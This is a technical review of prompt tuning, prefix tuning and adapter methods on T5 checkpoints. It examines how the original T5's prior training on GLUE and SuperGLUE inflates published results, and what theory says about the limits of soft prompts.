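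| Task | Prompt tuning, Base | Adapters, Base | Full fine-tuning, Base | Prompt tuning, Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.2 | 93.4 | 94.3 | 95.0 |
| BoolQ | 61.3 | 78.5 | 81.8 | 77.4 |
| QNLI | 52.3 | 91.6 | 92.6 | 93.0 |
| RTE | 45.3 | 78.4 | 80.6 | 79.1 |
| MNLI | 35.4 | 83.9 | 86.4 | 86.1 |
| CoLA | 0.0 | 44.7 | 51.5 | 55.6 |
| Average of all tasks | 48.8 | 65.6 | 68.0 | 65.9 |

The Base prompts did little or no better than guessing on MNLI, which has three possible answers, and on QNLI and RTE, which have two. Their BoolQ score of 61.3 is about what a model would get by always answering "yes", since that is the correct answer to about 62 per cent of the questions. They scored zero on CoLA, as a model would if it always gave the same answer. The prompts came close to full fine-tuning only on SST-2, the sentiment task.

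Adapters started from the same frozen weights and reached almost the full fine-tuning score, although they also train only a small share of the parameters (2.4 per cent here, compared with 0.03 per cent for the prompt). The weakness at this size is therefore specific to prompt tuning, not typical of parameter-efficient methods in general. A checkpoint with prior exposure to these tasks could change how the two methods rank, because prompt tuning has much more room to gain from that exposure than adapters, which have little.

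Prompt tuning can do better than this on the Base model, however. Liu, Lee and Yih (2022), in *Structured Prompt Tuning*, used the same adapted checkpoint and got 77.9 per cent on MNLI with ordinary prompt tuning, more than twice the score in *Delta Tuning*. Their prompt was shorter, at 20 vectors, and they used a different optimiser. They also found that the results of ordinary prompt tuning varied widely across learning rates of 0.01, 0.1 and 1. Lester and Constant likewise mention that their unusually large learning rate of 0.3 was important. Much of the shortfall in *Delta Tuning* is therefore probably a failure to find a good prompt, and a worse score on this checkpoint can reflect poor settings as easily as a poor method. *SuperPos-Prompt* (2024) reports that some later researchers had so much trouble tuning prompts on this checkpoint that they went back to the original T5.

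The comparison by Liu and colleagues is especially useful because both methods started from the same weights. Full fine-tuning led prompt tuning on GLUE by 4.9 points with the Small model (78.4 against 73.5) and by 4.1 with Base (83.3 against 79.2). Prior exposure adds at most about a point to full fine-tuning's GLUE score, so prompt tuning on an exposed Base model would need to gain around five points to catch up. It would need more on MNLI, where it trailed by 9.4 points.

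Even at 11 billion parameters, prompt tuning matches full fine-tuning only when it has many labeled examples. In *PPT*, Gu, Han and colleagues (2021) tested it on T5-XXL with 32 training examples per task and again with the full training sets. Their prompt vectors have 4,096 numbers each, the length used in T5.1.1's XXL and not in the original 11B model, so this result also comes from a checkpoint that had not been trained on the tasks.

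| Task | Prompt tuning, 32 examples | Full fine-tuning, 32 examples | Prompt tuning, all examples | Full fine-tuning, all examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 70.5 | 91.4 | 96.8 | 96.1 |
| BoolQ | 61.0 | 80.8 | 89.4 | 90.9 |
| RTE | 53.5 | 64.1 | 88.0 | 89.8 |
| CB (F1) | 50.7 | 86.5 | 94.3 | 94.6 |

With 32 examples, prompt tuning again scored about the same on BoolQ and RTE as always choosing the more common answer. Its SST-2 score had a standard deviation of 15.5 points over five runs. A short period of LM adaptation (10,000 steps) raised most of these scores slightly, but they remained far below those of full fine-tuning. With the whole training set, however, prompt tuning reached 88.0 on RTE using the same frozen model. A prompt could therefore get the model to do the task well, but 32 examples were too few to find one.

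Gu and colleagues also found that prompt tuning took longer to train than full fine-tuning. Each step is faster, but prompt tuning needs many more of them. In Lester and colleagues' experiments, a 100-vector prompt for BoolQ took almost four hours to converge on XXL, using 16 of Google's TPU chips.

A prompt takes little storage, but learning one on a checkpoint that has not been trained on the tasks requires plenty of labeled examples and either a very large model or carefully chosen settings. If a paper reports learning RTE from a few dozen examples with a small frozen T5, the first thing to check is whether that T5 checkpoint had already been trained on RTE.

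### SPoT: exposure in the open

Starting from a prompt that already works on related tasks can make it easier to find a good prompt for a new one. Vu, Lester and colleagues (2021), in *SPoT*, trained a soft prompt on GLUE and used it to initialize a separate prompt for each SuperGLUE task, keeping the model frozen in both stages. Several GLUE tasks closely resemble SuperGLUE tasks, so the exposure to related tasks is a deliberate and visible part of the method. It affects only the prompt, and running the method without the GLUE stage shows how much it contributes.

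SPoT matched or beat ordinary full fine-tuning on SuperGLUE at every model size, but only SPoT had also trained on GLUE. Vu and colleagues therefore added a baseline that fine-tuned the whole model on GLUE first and then on each SuperGLUE task. With the Base model, this baseline scored 79.2 and SPoT 73.2. At XXL, SPoT came out slightly ahead. When both methods had the same source tasks, full fine-tuning was clearly better in a small model and no longer better in the largest, which is much the same pattern as with ordinary prompt tuning.

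The original T5 gives a less fair comparison between soft prompts and full fine-tuning than SPoT does, even though both methods can start from the same exposed checkpoint. In SPoT, the prompt learns from GLUE only through its own vectors, while the baseline learns from it by updating all the weights. With the original T5, Google had already updated all the weights on GLUE and SuperGLUE before either method began. Prompt tuning therefore starts with the benefits of full-weight training on the task it is supposed to learn without such training, whereas full fine-tuning would have done that training anyway.

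SPoT's source and target tasks overlap on RTE, which belongs to both GLUE and SuperGLUE. A prompt trained on all of GLUE has therefore been trained on one of SuperGLUE's eight tasks before the second stage starts. This makes SPoT's RTE score a poor measure of transfer to a new task, but a baseline that also uses all of GLUE is trained on the same RTE examples.

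## What a tuned prompt can and cannot teach a frozen model

Prior exposure should help prompt tuning more than full fine-tuning, because a soft prompt has to work with the computations the frozen weights already perform. Since 2023, several groups have tried to make this argument precise, with proofs and with experiments on very small models. Most of their results support it, but some show that prompts can do more than select an existing skill.

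### One attention layer with a prefix

Attention layers are the part of a transformer in which tokens exchange information. For each token, the layer computes a weighted average of vectors from all the tokens in the input. Token *i* has a query vector q_i, and token *j* has a key k_j and a value v_j. The weight that *i* gives to *j* is

a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_r exp(q_i · k_r / √d)

where *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. The sum runs over all the tokens, so the weights add up to 1. The output at position *i* is t_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j.

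Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, calculated what changes when a trained vector *s* goes in front of the input. The input tokens keep their queries and keys, so the numerators stay the same, and the only difference is one more term in the denominator. If b_i is the share of attention that token *i* now gives to *s*, then

a′_ij = (1 − b_i) a_ij

t′_i = (1 − b_i) t_i + b_i v_s

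Suppose a token attends to three words with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a prefix then takes half of its attention. The weights fall to 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, but the first word still has twice the weight of the second. The new output is half the old one plus a multiple of v_s, a vector that is the same for every input. If the layer does not already link a word in an RTE hypothesis to its counterpart in the premise, no prefix can make that layer do so. Full fine-tuning can, because it changes the matrices that produce the queries and keys.

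A longer prefix allows more directions for the added vector, up to one per prefix position, but training may not use them. Petrov and colleagues trained a ten-vector prefix for GPT-2. In the first layer, the split of attention among the ten vectors hardly varied between inputs, so together they acted much like one fixed vector. The split varied more in some other layers.

The calculation is for prefix tuning, which trains separate vectors for every layer. Prompt tuning trains vectors only at the input, and the frozen layers compute the activations at those positions in later layers. Soft prompts are therefore equivalent to only a subset of the possible prefixes, so any limit on what a prefix can do also applies to soft prompts.

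In a deep model the restriction is looser, because the second layer receives vectors that the prefix has already altered, so its attention can change. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) also notes that the pretrained attention pattern stays fixed only at the lowest layer that has a prefix. Petrov and colleagues worked out the effect for two attention layers with nothing between them. The second layer's score for a pair of tokens becomes the original score scaled down, plus a constant and two terms that each depend on the content of only one of the tokens. So a prefix can make the second layer favour certain tokens, but it can't give the layer a new way of matching one token with another.

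### Old and new tasks in small models

To test the idea, Petrov and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of ten digits. The first learned only to sort in ascending order. The others learned four tasks: sorting up, sorting down, adding 1 to every digit and adding 2. The input didn't indicate which task to perform, so before tuning these models got each one right only about a quarter of the time.

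| Tasks in pretraining | Task after pretraining | Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort up | Sort down | Full fine-tuning | 85% |
| Sort up | Sort down | Prefix, 1 vector | 0% |
| All four | Each of the four | Prefix, 1 vector | 90–98% |
| All four (40 layers) | Sort up, then add 1 | Prefix, 12 vectors | 93% |
| All four (40 layers) | Count repeats of each digit | Prefix, 12 vectors | 1% |
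| All four (4 layers) | Count repeats of each digit | Prefix, 12 vectors | 0% |
| All four (4 layers) | Count repeats of each digit | LoRA, same number of parameters | 92% |

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adds small trainable matrices to the frozen weights. A model tuned this way learned to count repeats with no more trainable parameters than the prefix had, so a lack of parameters does not explain why the prefix failed.

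The third row is the closest to prompt tuning on the original T5, where the frozen model has already trained on the evaluated task. Adding one vector was enough to make a model that had guessed among four tasks reliably do the right one. Petrov and colleagues think the attention layer computes all four answers in parallel and the added vector biases the later layers towards one of them.

A longer series of tests produced some exceptions. With 100 vectors, the 16-layer and 32-layer models reached about 50 per cent on a filtering task that also requires counting repeats and is not a combination of the pretraining tasks, so a prompt can sometimes go beyond the skills learned in pretraining. Training can also fail to find a prompt for a skill the model already has. In a single run, a 50-vector prefix failed on three of the four tasks that the 32-layer model had trained on.

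Petrov and colleagues have also softened their main claim. In an early abstract of *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, they described soft prompting and prefix tuning as "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning. They changed "strictly" to "potentially" in the 2024 version.

### Prompting as a choice among pretraining tasks

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, reach a similar conclusion without looking inside the layers. They treat pretraining data as coming from many tasks, τ, each with its own probability P(τ). A model that minimises its prediction error on such data comes to behave like a Bayesian predictor, which weighs the predictions suited to each task by how likely that task is, given the text so far. A prompt *s* is additional evidence about the task:

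P(τ | s) ∝ P(s | τ) P(τ)

If the target is a single task with a pretraining probability above zero, then after some long enough prompt, the ideal predictor will assign that task a probability close to one, and its predictions will be nearly optimal.

A rough calculation shows that this can take very little information. CB supplied about one in 27,000 examples in the original T5 Base model's mixture, by the earlier estimate. An ideal predictor would need about 15 bits of evidence to raise the probability of CB from that level to one half, and one token from T5's vocabulary of 32,000 can carry that much.

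Genewein and colleagues describe two kinds of target for which no prompt may be good enough. One is a mixture of tasks, because evidence tends to concentrate belief on a single task. The other is a substantially new task, which requires behaviour unlike anything in pretraining. They tested the first with coin flips, but for the second they rely on the theory and on the findings of Petrov and colleagues.

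They pretrained two small networks, a one-layer transformer and an LSTM (an older, recurrent design), on sequences of 100 flips, each from a coin with a different probability of heads between 0 and 1. They then adapted the networks to one coin that lands heads with probability 0.2. A soft prompt of six vectors brought both networks to the best possible performance, but none of the 64 possible prompts of six ordinary flips did. For example, after one head in six flips, the ideal predictor estimates the chance of heads at (1 + 1) / (6 + 2) = 0.25, and a few more flips can still change that estimate a lot. Soft vectors do better because they can put the network into states that no real sequence of flips produces.

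The second target was an equal mixture of two coins, with probabilities of heads of 0.2 and 0.8. After six heads in ten flips, the best predictor for this pair gives another head a probability of about 0.76, while the best predictor for the pretraining coins gives it 0.58. No prompt, whether of six vectors or 25, closed the gap completely, but full fine-tuning did, as did LoRA on the transformer. This limit seldom matters on GLUE or SuperGLUE, where researchers normally tune one prompt per task. The restriction on new tasks matters more, but Genewein and colleagues concede that it is hard to say what is substantially new to a large model, because nobody knows exactly which tasks its pretraining text contains.

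One of their results does not fit the view that prompts select among tasks a model has already learned. They also tuned soft prompts for a transformer with random weights, which had learned no tasks, and it came close to the best possible predictions on the two-coin mixture. Its performance fell quickly beyond 50 flips, the length used in tuning. Random weights are much less useful for language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) compared tuned prefixes on pretrained and random versions of GPT-2, and the random version barely beat always giving the most common answer.

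### Why a universal prompt is no contradiction

*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for any error tolerance, a single transformer can be constructed that prompts can steer to approximate any function whose output changes at no more than a fixed rate as the input changes. Because that transformer is constructed for the proof, the theorem doesn't rule out limits on what a prompt can teach a given pretrained model.

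The construction rounds inputs and outputs to a grid, which leaves a finite number of functions. With 100 possible inputs and 100 possible outputs, there are 100¹⁰⁰ functions. Each function gets its own prompt, and the transformer's weights encode a rule for mapping a prompt and an input to the right output. The prompt therefore selects a function that the weights already cover, and ordinary pretraining is not guaranteed to produce such weights.

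The same paper proves that prompts have limits when the weights are fixed in advance. Given a single transformer layer that meets some mild conditions, Wang and colleagues construct two training examples such that no prompt, however long, can fit both. The examples end in the same token but require different outputs at that position. Because the token has the same query in both examples, the prompt's contribution there points in the same direction in both and can differ only in size. Wang and colleagues choose the examples so that no single direction works for both.

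On three datasets built this way, adding prompt vectors eventually stopped reducing the error. Training the layer's feed-forward part, fully or with LoRA, reduced it to almost zero.

The two theorems are compatible because they treat the weights differently. The first shows that weights can be chosen so that every function has a prompt that produces it. The second shows that when the weights are already fixed, some tasks have no prompt that solves them. The second theorem is the relevant one for someone who downloads a T5 checkpoint and tunes only the prompt, since the weights were set in advance.

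Wang and colleagues' results for deeper models are weaker. They prove that prompts cannot fit datasets in which two inputs share an output, but only if no layer magnifies the differences between its inputs. A prompt with large enough vectors can break that condition. When they tuned a prompt for LLaMA 7B on RTE, its spectral norm, a measure of its size, kept growing until the training loss levelled off. The proof also concerns exact output vectors, while a benchmark only requires the right label to score highest.

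Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, go further than the first theorem by showing that a single attention layer can approximate any function in a similar class even when its weights are random rather than specially designed. This works because the prompt stores the data. Each prompt vector encodes a sample input with its output, and the layer averages the stored outputs, giving more weight to those whose inputs are close to the query.

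That is real learning through a prompt, but it takes many vectors. For inputs that vary in ten dimensions, halving the bound on the error takes about 64 times as many vectors, even for the smoothest functions that the theorem covers. The query is also a single token, so the layer never has to relate one part of the input to another. A prefix cannot teach it to do that, and RTE and MNLI depend on such relations. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) likewise finds that the number of separate items a transformer can memorise from a prompt grows at most linearly with the prompt's length.

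### Newer evidence from full-sized models

*ReasonCACHE* (Gupta, Isola and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the view that prefixes can teach a frozen model only a little. They trained prefixes for every layer of a frozen seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on worked solutions to reasoning problems. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the prefixes scored 41.92 per cent, higher than both LoRA and full fine-tuning. They also prove that a prefix can produce some changes that LoRA cannot, because a prefix adds its own vectors while LoRA acts only through the input tokens.

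This makes it hard to maintain that prefixes are always weaker. It is weaker evidence about whether they can teach a new task, because the Qwen model had already been instruction-trained and may well have had the relevant skills. Full fine-tuning can also lose for reasons other than a lack of expressive power, such as overfitting. Ordinary prompt tuning, the method at issue with T5, brought only modest gains in the same experiments. Gupta and colleagues attribute the difference to the frozen layers, which restrict what an input vector can become in higher layers.

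In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that a short prompt written in ordinary words will probably not enable a transformer to do a long task it cannot already do. In a small experiment that illustrates this, reported in *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) gave several open models three solved examples of a logical operation on bits, then added the operation's name. Adding "XOR" raised accuracy substantially, but adding "XNOR", the name of the opposite operation, did not help. "XOR" is about 15 times as common in recent books, so the models had probably seen it used far more often. A keyword seems to help when a model has learned to associate it with a skill during pretraining, though this comparison involves only two words.

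### How far the proofs apply to T5

The single-layer formula holds in T5's encoder because T5 represents position by the distance between tokens, and a prompt at the front leaves the distances within the input unchanged. But the attention pattern stays strictly fixed only in the first encoder layer, out of 12 in Base and 24 in XXL. Beyond that layer, there is no proof that a prompt cannot teach T5 a particular benchmark task. Petrov and colleagues leave open how far their limits apply to large pretrained models.

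The proofs also concern whether a good prompt exists, but training may fail to find it. This happened with MNLI on LM-adapted T5.1.1 Base, where some settings produced poor prompts and others produced a much better one. For T5, exposure may therefore matter as much by making a good prompt easier to find as by making one possible. On the original T5, a good prompt certainly exists, because a soft prompt can exactly copy the vectors of a pretraining prefix such as "cola sentence:".

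The amount of labelled data also matters. Thirty-two CB labels, with three possible answers each, carry at most about 51 bits of information. Picking CB out of the pretraining mixture takes about 15 bits, but 51 bits is very little from which to learn what entailment is. Gradient descent is far less efficient than an ideal predictor, so these figures show only how different identifying a task is from learning one.

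Prompt tuning should therefore gain the most from a checkpoint's prior exposure to the evaluated task, and full fine-tuning the least, because a prompt only has to select a skill the model has already stored. Adapters and LoRA should fall in between, because they can change how the model processes the input. Prompt tuning should gain most where it was weakest on T5.1.1, in the smaller models and with few labels, and almost nothing at XXL with a full training set. This prediction would be wrong if prompt tuning on a small exposed T5 gained no more than full fine-tuning did.

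## The return to the original T5, and a re-run on the other checkpoint

Lester and colleagues introduced prompt tuning on T5.1.1, which had no labelled tasks in its pretraining. Several later papers on improving the method used the original T5 instead, mostly because T5.1.1 was reputed to be hard to tune. Their GLUE and SuperGLUE scores therefore come from a model that had already trained on those tasks. When another group re-ran two of the new methods on LM-adapted T5.1.1, neither matched its published scores.

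### Why later papers went back

In *ATTEMPT*, Asai, Salehi and colleagues (2022) combined soft prompts from several tasks. They tuned one prompt on each of several large datasets, such as MNLI and QQP, and then trained a small attention network to mix these source prompts with a new one, in proportions that depend on the input. They kept the language model frozen. They explain in a footnote that they tried five learning rates and five batch sizes on LM-adapted T5.1.1 but could not reproduce the results of Lester and colleagues. They found the checkpoint especially sensitive, so they used the original T5. The footnote does not mention the labelled tasks in the original T5's pretraining.

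Short training may explain part of the failure. Asai and colleagues trained on small datasets for 20 epochs (passes through the data) with 32 examples per step, which is about 156 steps for CB's 250 examples. For their baselines, they also raised the learning rate gradually over the first 500 steps, so a CB run would have ended before the rate reached its full value. Lester and colleagues trained each prompt for 30,000 steps. If the search on T5.1.1 kept the shorter schedule, changing the learning rate or batch size probably would not have made up for the missing steps.

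Asai and colleagues also had a precedent for using the original T5. *COMPACTER* (Karimi Mahabadi, Henderson and Ruder, 2021) had compared a dozen parameter-efficient methods on T5 Base with 222 million parameters. That count matches the original checkpoint, since LM-adapted T5.1.1 Base has about 248 million. The extra 25 million or so are in T5.1.1's separate output matrix (roughly 32,000 vocabulary entries times 768 numbers each). The parameter count is a useful check when a paper says only "T5-Base".

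Razdaibiedina, Mao and colleagues (2023) also used the original T5 in *Residual Prompt Tuning*. They acknowledge in a footnote that Lester and colleagues had reported better results with T5.1.1, but cite *COMPACTER* and *ATTEMPT* for its instability. In *DePT*, Shi and Lipani (2023) shortened the soft prompt and used the saved parameters for small trained changes to the input tokens' vectors. They ran most of their experiments on the 220-million-parameter version of the original T5. Tang, Hu and Liu (2025) refined that idea in *ADePT*, and state in an appendix that they used the original checkpoint rather than the LM-adapted one because *ATTEMPT* and *DePT* had done so.

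Neither Razdaibiedina and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues mention that the original T5 had trained on GLUE and SuperGLUE, and neither does the main text of *DePT*. Shi and Lipani come close when they suggest that prompt tuning may be the better option when a model already partly understands a task and mainly needs the right prompt. That describes the original T5 on GLUE very well, but they are writing about language models in general.

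### The re-run on LM-adapted T5.1.1

SadraeiJavaeri and colleagues objected in *SuperPos-Prompt* that comparisons on the original T5 may be misleading, because the model does not have to learn these tasks and only needs a prompt that brings out what it has already learned. They therefore tested earlier methods on the Small and Base sizes of LM-adapted T5.1.1, using 13 GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks. For Residual Prompt Tuning and ATTEMPT, they used the settings from the original papers. Every prompt had ten vectors, and training lasted 80 epochs.

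They also tested a new method, SuperPos, which builds each prompt vector as a weighted sum of token embeddings:

p_i = Σ_j w_ij e_j

Here e_1 to e_128 start as the embeddings of 128 randomly chosen tokens from the model's vocabulary, and training adjusts both the embeddings and the weights w_ij. Residual Prompt Tuning passes each prompt vector p_i through a small network φ and adds the result to the vector, giving p_i + φ(p_i). In both methods the extra parameters only help training find a good prompt, so the experimenter can keep the finished vectors and discard the rest.

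The averages for the Base model were:

| Method | With dropout | Without dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt tuning | 35.3 | 36.1 |
| Residual Prompt Tuning | 56.0 | 70.8 |
| SuperPos | 68.0 | 75.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 76.7 | not tested |

Moving plain prompt tuning to an unexposed model probably lowers its scores by much less than the re-run suggests. SadraeiJavaeri and colleagues gave a run zero if the model did not reliably produce valid labels, even if many of its answers were right. Without dropout, plain prompt tuning scored zero on five of the 13 tasks for this reason. On the other eight it averaged 58.6, against 72.1 for SuperPos, so the gap falls from 40 points to about 13. Lester and colleagues also got much higher scores from plain prompts on this checkpoint. The early papers by the Google group report a SuperGLUE average of 63.1 for Base, which has become the standard figure.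 Those prompts had 100 vectors and were trained with a learning rate of 0.3, while the re-run used ten vectors and a rate of 0.01.

The full fine-tuning baseline may also be too low. SadraeiJavaeri and colleagues chose a learning rate of 0.00001 to preserve the pretrained weights, a thirtieth of the rate in *ATTEMPT*. The fine-tuned Base model scored only 53.5 F1 on CB and 57 per cent on COPA, where guessing gives 50. So we can't safely conclude from the table that SuperPos comes within a point of full fine-tuning.

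ATTEMPT is missing from the averages because the re-run covered only nine tasks and left out the four that supply its source prompts. With the Base model, ATTEMPT failed to produce valid labels on six of the nine tasks with dropout and on four without it. The method gets its source prompts from ordinary prompt tuning on datasets such as MNLI and QQP, and prompt tuning performed badly on this checkpoint. If the source prompts were as poor as the plain prompts in the same table, the attention network had little useful to combine.

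The order of two methods changes with the checkpoint. On the original T5, ATTEMPT led Residual Prompt Tuning by 1.5 points on five SuperGLUE tasks (70.5 against 69.0). On LM-adapted T5.1.1 without dropout, Residual Prompt Tuning averaged 66.1 on the nine shared tasks and ATTEMPT 32.4. This reversal comes entirely from the tasks on which ATTEMPT scored zero. ATTEMPT scored higher on four of the five tasks where both methods gave valid labels. These averages therefore reflect how easily each method fails on an unfamiliar checkpoint more than how well it works when training succeeds.

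### Dropout as a second explanation

Switching dropout off raised Residual Prompt Tuning's score by almost 15 points and SuperPos's by almost 8. SadraeiJavaeri and colleagues suggest that dropout restricts ten prompt vectors too much because they already have so little freedom. Another possible reason is that Google pretrained the original T5 with dropout and T5.1.1 without it. Dropout disturbs a frozen T5.1.1 in a way that pretraining did not, and the weights cannot adapt as they can in full fine-tuning.

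If so, some of T5.1.1's reputation for instability does not come from exposure. The common T5 software applies dropout during training by default, and a group that kept the default would have found the original T5 easier to prompt even if neither model had trained on GLUE. Dropout cannot be the full explanation, though, because switching it off barely helped plain prompt tuning on Base.

### The same method on both checkpoints

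SadraeiJavaeri and colleagues could not match the published results of the earlier methods on LM-adapted T5.1.1, so they also ran SuperPos on the original T5 Base. It averaged 81.2, which was 5.4 points higher than on T5.1.1, the unexposed model. Of the results in these papers, this comparison comes closest to a fair measurement of the checkpoint's effect, because one group used the same method, prompt length and dropout setting on both models. Where a task has two metrics, the table gives their average.

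| Task | LM-adapted T5.1.1 Base | Original T5 Base | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB | 80.2 | 96.9 | +16.7 |
| MultiRC | 48.9 | 59.3 | +10.4 |
| RTE | 70.4 | 80.1 | +9.7 |
| BoolQ | 74.0 | 81.3 | +7.3 |
| QQP | 84.1 | 89.3 | +5.2 |
| MNLI | 81.0 | 86.0 | +5.0 |
| COPA | 62.0 | 66.0 | +4.0 |
| QNLI | 89.8 | 93.5 | +3.7 |
| MRPC | 87.6 | 91.0 | +3.4 |
| CoLA | 56.5 | 59.7 | +3.2 |
| STS-B | 88.6 | 90.2 | +1.6 |
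| SST-2 | 94.2 | 94.4 | +0.2 |
| WiC | 67.6 | 67.6 | 0.0 |

CB gains the most, as expected for the task with the fewest training examples, although its accuracy gain is only eight more correct answers out of 56. RTE also gains a lot. The other results are less consistent. COPA, with 400 training examples, gains less than MNLI, with 393,000, and WiC gains nothing even though the original T5 had trained on it.

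Experiments by Raffel and colleagues suggested that exposure adds at most about one point to full fine-tuning. If exposure were the only difference between the checkpoints, it would have added four or five points more to SuperPos than to full fine-tuning. That would be enough to reverse their order, since full fine-tuning led SuperPos by 0.9 points on the unexposed model.

### STS-B, worked through

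STS-B shows most clearly how a prompt benefits from exposure, because its answers have such an unusual form. T5's format rounds the human ratings to the nearest 0.2, so 3.87 becomes "3.8" and there are 21 possible targets, from "1.0" to "5.0". A model trained only to continue ordinary text is unlikely to follow two sentences with a decimal number, let alone one on this scale. The original T5 Base had been trained on every STS-B training pair in this format, about 300 times each by the earlier estimate.

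Asai and colleagues report a score of 89.5 for plain prompt tuning on the original T5 Base, 0.2 below full fine-tuning. The score is the correlation with human ratings, multiplied by 100. In the re-run on LM-adapted T5.1.1 Base, plain prompt tuning scored zero with and without dropout, which means only that the model did not reliably write valid numbers.

The unexposed LM-adapted T5.1.1 Base scored 88.6 using SuperPos with the model's weights frozen. The trained SuperPos prompt is the same size and kind as the one plain prompt tuning produces, so a good prompt existed for this checkpoint, but plain prompt tuning did not find it.

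On the original T5, finding one takes almost no effort. In Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' experiments, a prompt that started from random numbers scored 90 on STS-B, though the same procedure got 0.5 on CoLA and 47 on MNLI. Shi and Lipani quote results for plain prompt tuning with very few examples:

| Labelled examples | STS-B | MNLI | QNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 88.8 | 40.1 | 40.4 | 53.0 |
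| 16 | 87.8 | 41.5 | 59.9 | 50.9 |
| 32 | 87.5 | 37.0 | 56.7 | 50.9 |

Four sentence pairs cannot teach a model a 21-step scale of similarity, and going from four examples to 32 did not improve the score. Using the full training set added less than two points. For comparison, SadraeiJavaeri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much larger model, one solved STS-B example and got a correlation of 35. The score of 88.8 is hard to explain unless the original T5 had already learned the task, including its answer format.

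The original T5 had also trained on MNLI, QNLI and SST-2, but a few examples did not bring out those skills. The input layout alone may have been enough to trigger the STS-B routine, while the other tasks needed a prompt that could not be learned from four or 32 examples. A model that has already trained on a task can therefore still do poorly on it if the prompt is poor.

### A seven-point gain measured across two checkpoints

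Razdaibiedina and colleagues report in their abstract that their method improves on prompt tuning by seven points with T5 Base. With prompts of 100 vectors, it averaged 70.5 on SuperGLUE, against 63.1 for plain prompt tuning. But they ran only their own method. For plain prompt tuning, their appendix gives only the average, which they took from Lester and colleagues and from Vu and colleagues. Both of those papers used LM-adapted T5.1.1, so the seven-point difference reflects a change of checkpoint as well as a change of method.

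The table below sets this figure beside other comparisons from the paper, most of them on a single checkpoint:

| Comparison on SuperGLUE tasks | Plain | Residual | Gain | Source of the plain score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 100 vectors, 8 tasks | 63.1 | 70.5 | 7.4 | copied, LM-adapted T5.1.1 |
| Large, 100 vectors, 8 tasks | 74.5 | 74.5 | 0.0 | copied, LM-adapted T5.1.1 |
| Base, 10 vectors, 8 tasks | 62.5 | 65.2 | 2.7 | own run, original T5 |
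| Large, 10 vectors, 8 tasks | 68.7 | 71.4 | 2.7 | own run, original T5 |
| Large, 100 vectors, 4 tasks | 83.6 | 84.4 | 0.8 | own run, original T5 |
| Base, 100 vectors, 5 tasks | 57.8 | 69.0 | 11.2 | copied from *ATTEMPT*, original T5 |

When Razdaibiedina and colleagues ran both methods themselves on all eight tasks with T5, the gain was 2.7 points. In their comparison of prompt lengths, which used four tasks and the Large model, the gain was 0.8 points with 100 vectors. The paper has no eight-task score for plain prompts of 100 vectors on the original T5 Base, so how much of the 7.4 points comes from the method cannot be determined.

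Exposure does not inflate every gain measured across the two checkpoints. With the Large model, the same kind of comparison shows no gain, although Residual Prompt Tuning again used the exposed model and the plain baseline did not. Lester and colleagues trained for longer and tuned carefully, which may have cancelled the advantage. Their plain prompts on the unexposed Base model scored 63.1, slightly above the 62.5 that Razdaibiedina and colleagues got with ten-vector prompts on the exposed one. Tuning effort and prompt length can evidently matter as much as exposure.

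The largest gain in the table, 11.2 points, has a different cause. Both scores come from the original T5, but the comparison is still unfair because the plain baseline, taken from *ATTEMPT*, was undertrained. It scored 61.7 on BoolQ and 48.9 on WiC with 100 vectors, while Razdaibiedina and colleagues' own plain prompts scored 78.0 and 66.2 with ten.

### Adapters with and without exposure

Exposure should help adapters less than it helps soft prompts, but at first sight the published results suggest that it helps them considerably. On the web-text baseline of Raffel and colleagues, the best of four adapter sizes scored about 64.3 on SuperGLUE, seven points below full fine-tuning. On GLUE the gap was just under two points. On the exposed checkpoint the SuperGLUE gap disappears:

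| Checkpoint | Method | GLUE | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 baseline, web text only | Full fine-tuning | 83.3 | 71.4 |
| T5 baseline, web text only | Best adapter | 81.5 | 64.3 |
| Original T5 Base, *COMPACTER* | Full fine-tuning | 86.5 | 70.1 |
| Original T5 Base, *COMPACTER* | Adapter | 85.8 | 70.6 |
| Original T5 Base, *COMPACTER* | Compacter | 86.6 | 71.6 |
| Original T5 Base, *ATTEMPT* | Full fine-tuning | 84.9 | 73.9 |
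| Original T5 Base, *ATTEMPT* | Adapter | 84.5 | 75.7 |

The studies use different tasks and splits, so only the gaps within one study are comparable. The results from *COMPACTER* and *ATTEMPT* are also not independent. Asai and colleagues used Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' code for adapters and prompt tuning, and the two papers' GLUE scores for adapters and full fine-tuning agree to the first decimal place on every task.

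Compacter is a compressed adapter. An ordinary adapter multiplies each token's vector by a matrix W to shrink it, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies by another matrix to restore the original length. Compacter builds W from smaller pieces:

W = Σ_i A_i ⊗ (s_i t_iᵀ)

Here ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which replaces each entry of A_i with that entry times the whole second matrix. All the layers share the small matrices A_i, while each adapter has its own vectors s_i and t_i. An ordinary k by d adapter matrix has k × d parameters, while this construction needs only about k + d. The smallest version trained 0.047 per cent of the model's weights and matched full fine-tuning.

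Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues conclude that adapting a pretrained model takes comparatively few additional parameters. They also find that Compacter beats full fine-tuning when each GLUE task has 100 to 4,000 training examples. Both conclusions would be more convincing if they came from a model that had not seen GLUE. Another method in their comparison trained only about 20,000 parameters and came within 1.05 points of full fine-tuning on GLUE. Because the original T5 had already trained on these tasks, that result may reflect how few parameters a model needs to return to a familiar task.

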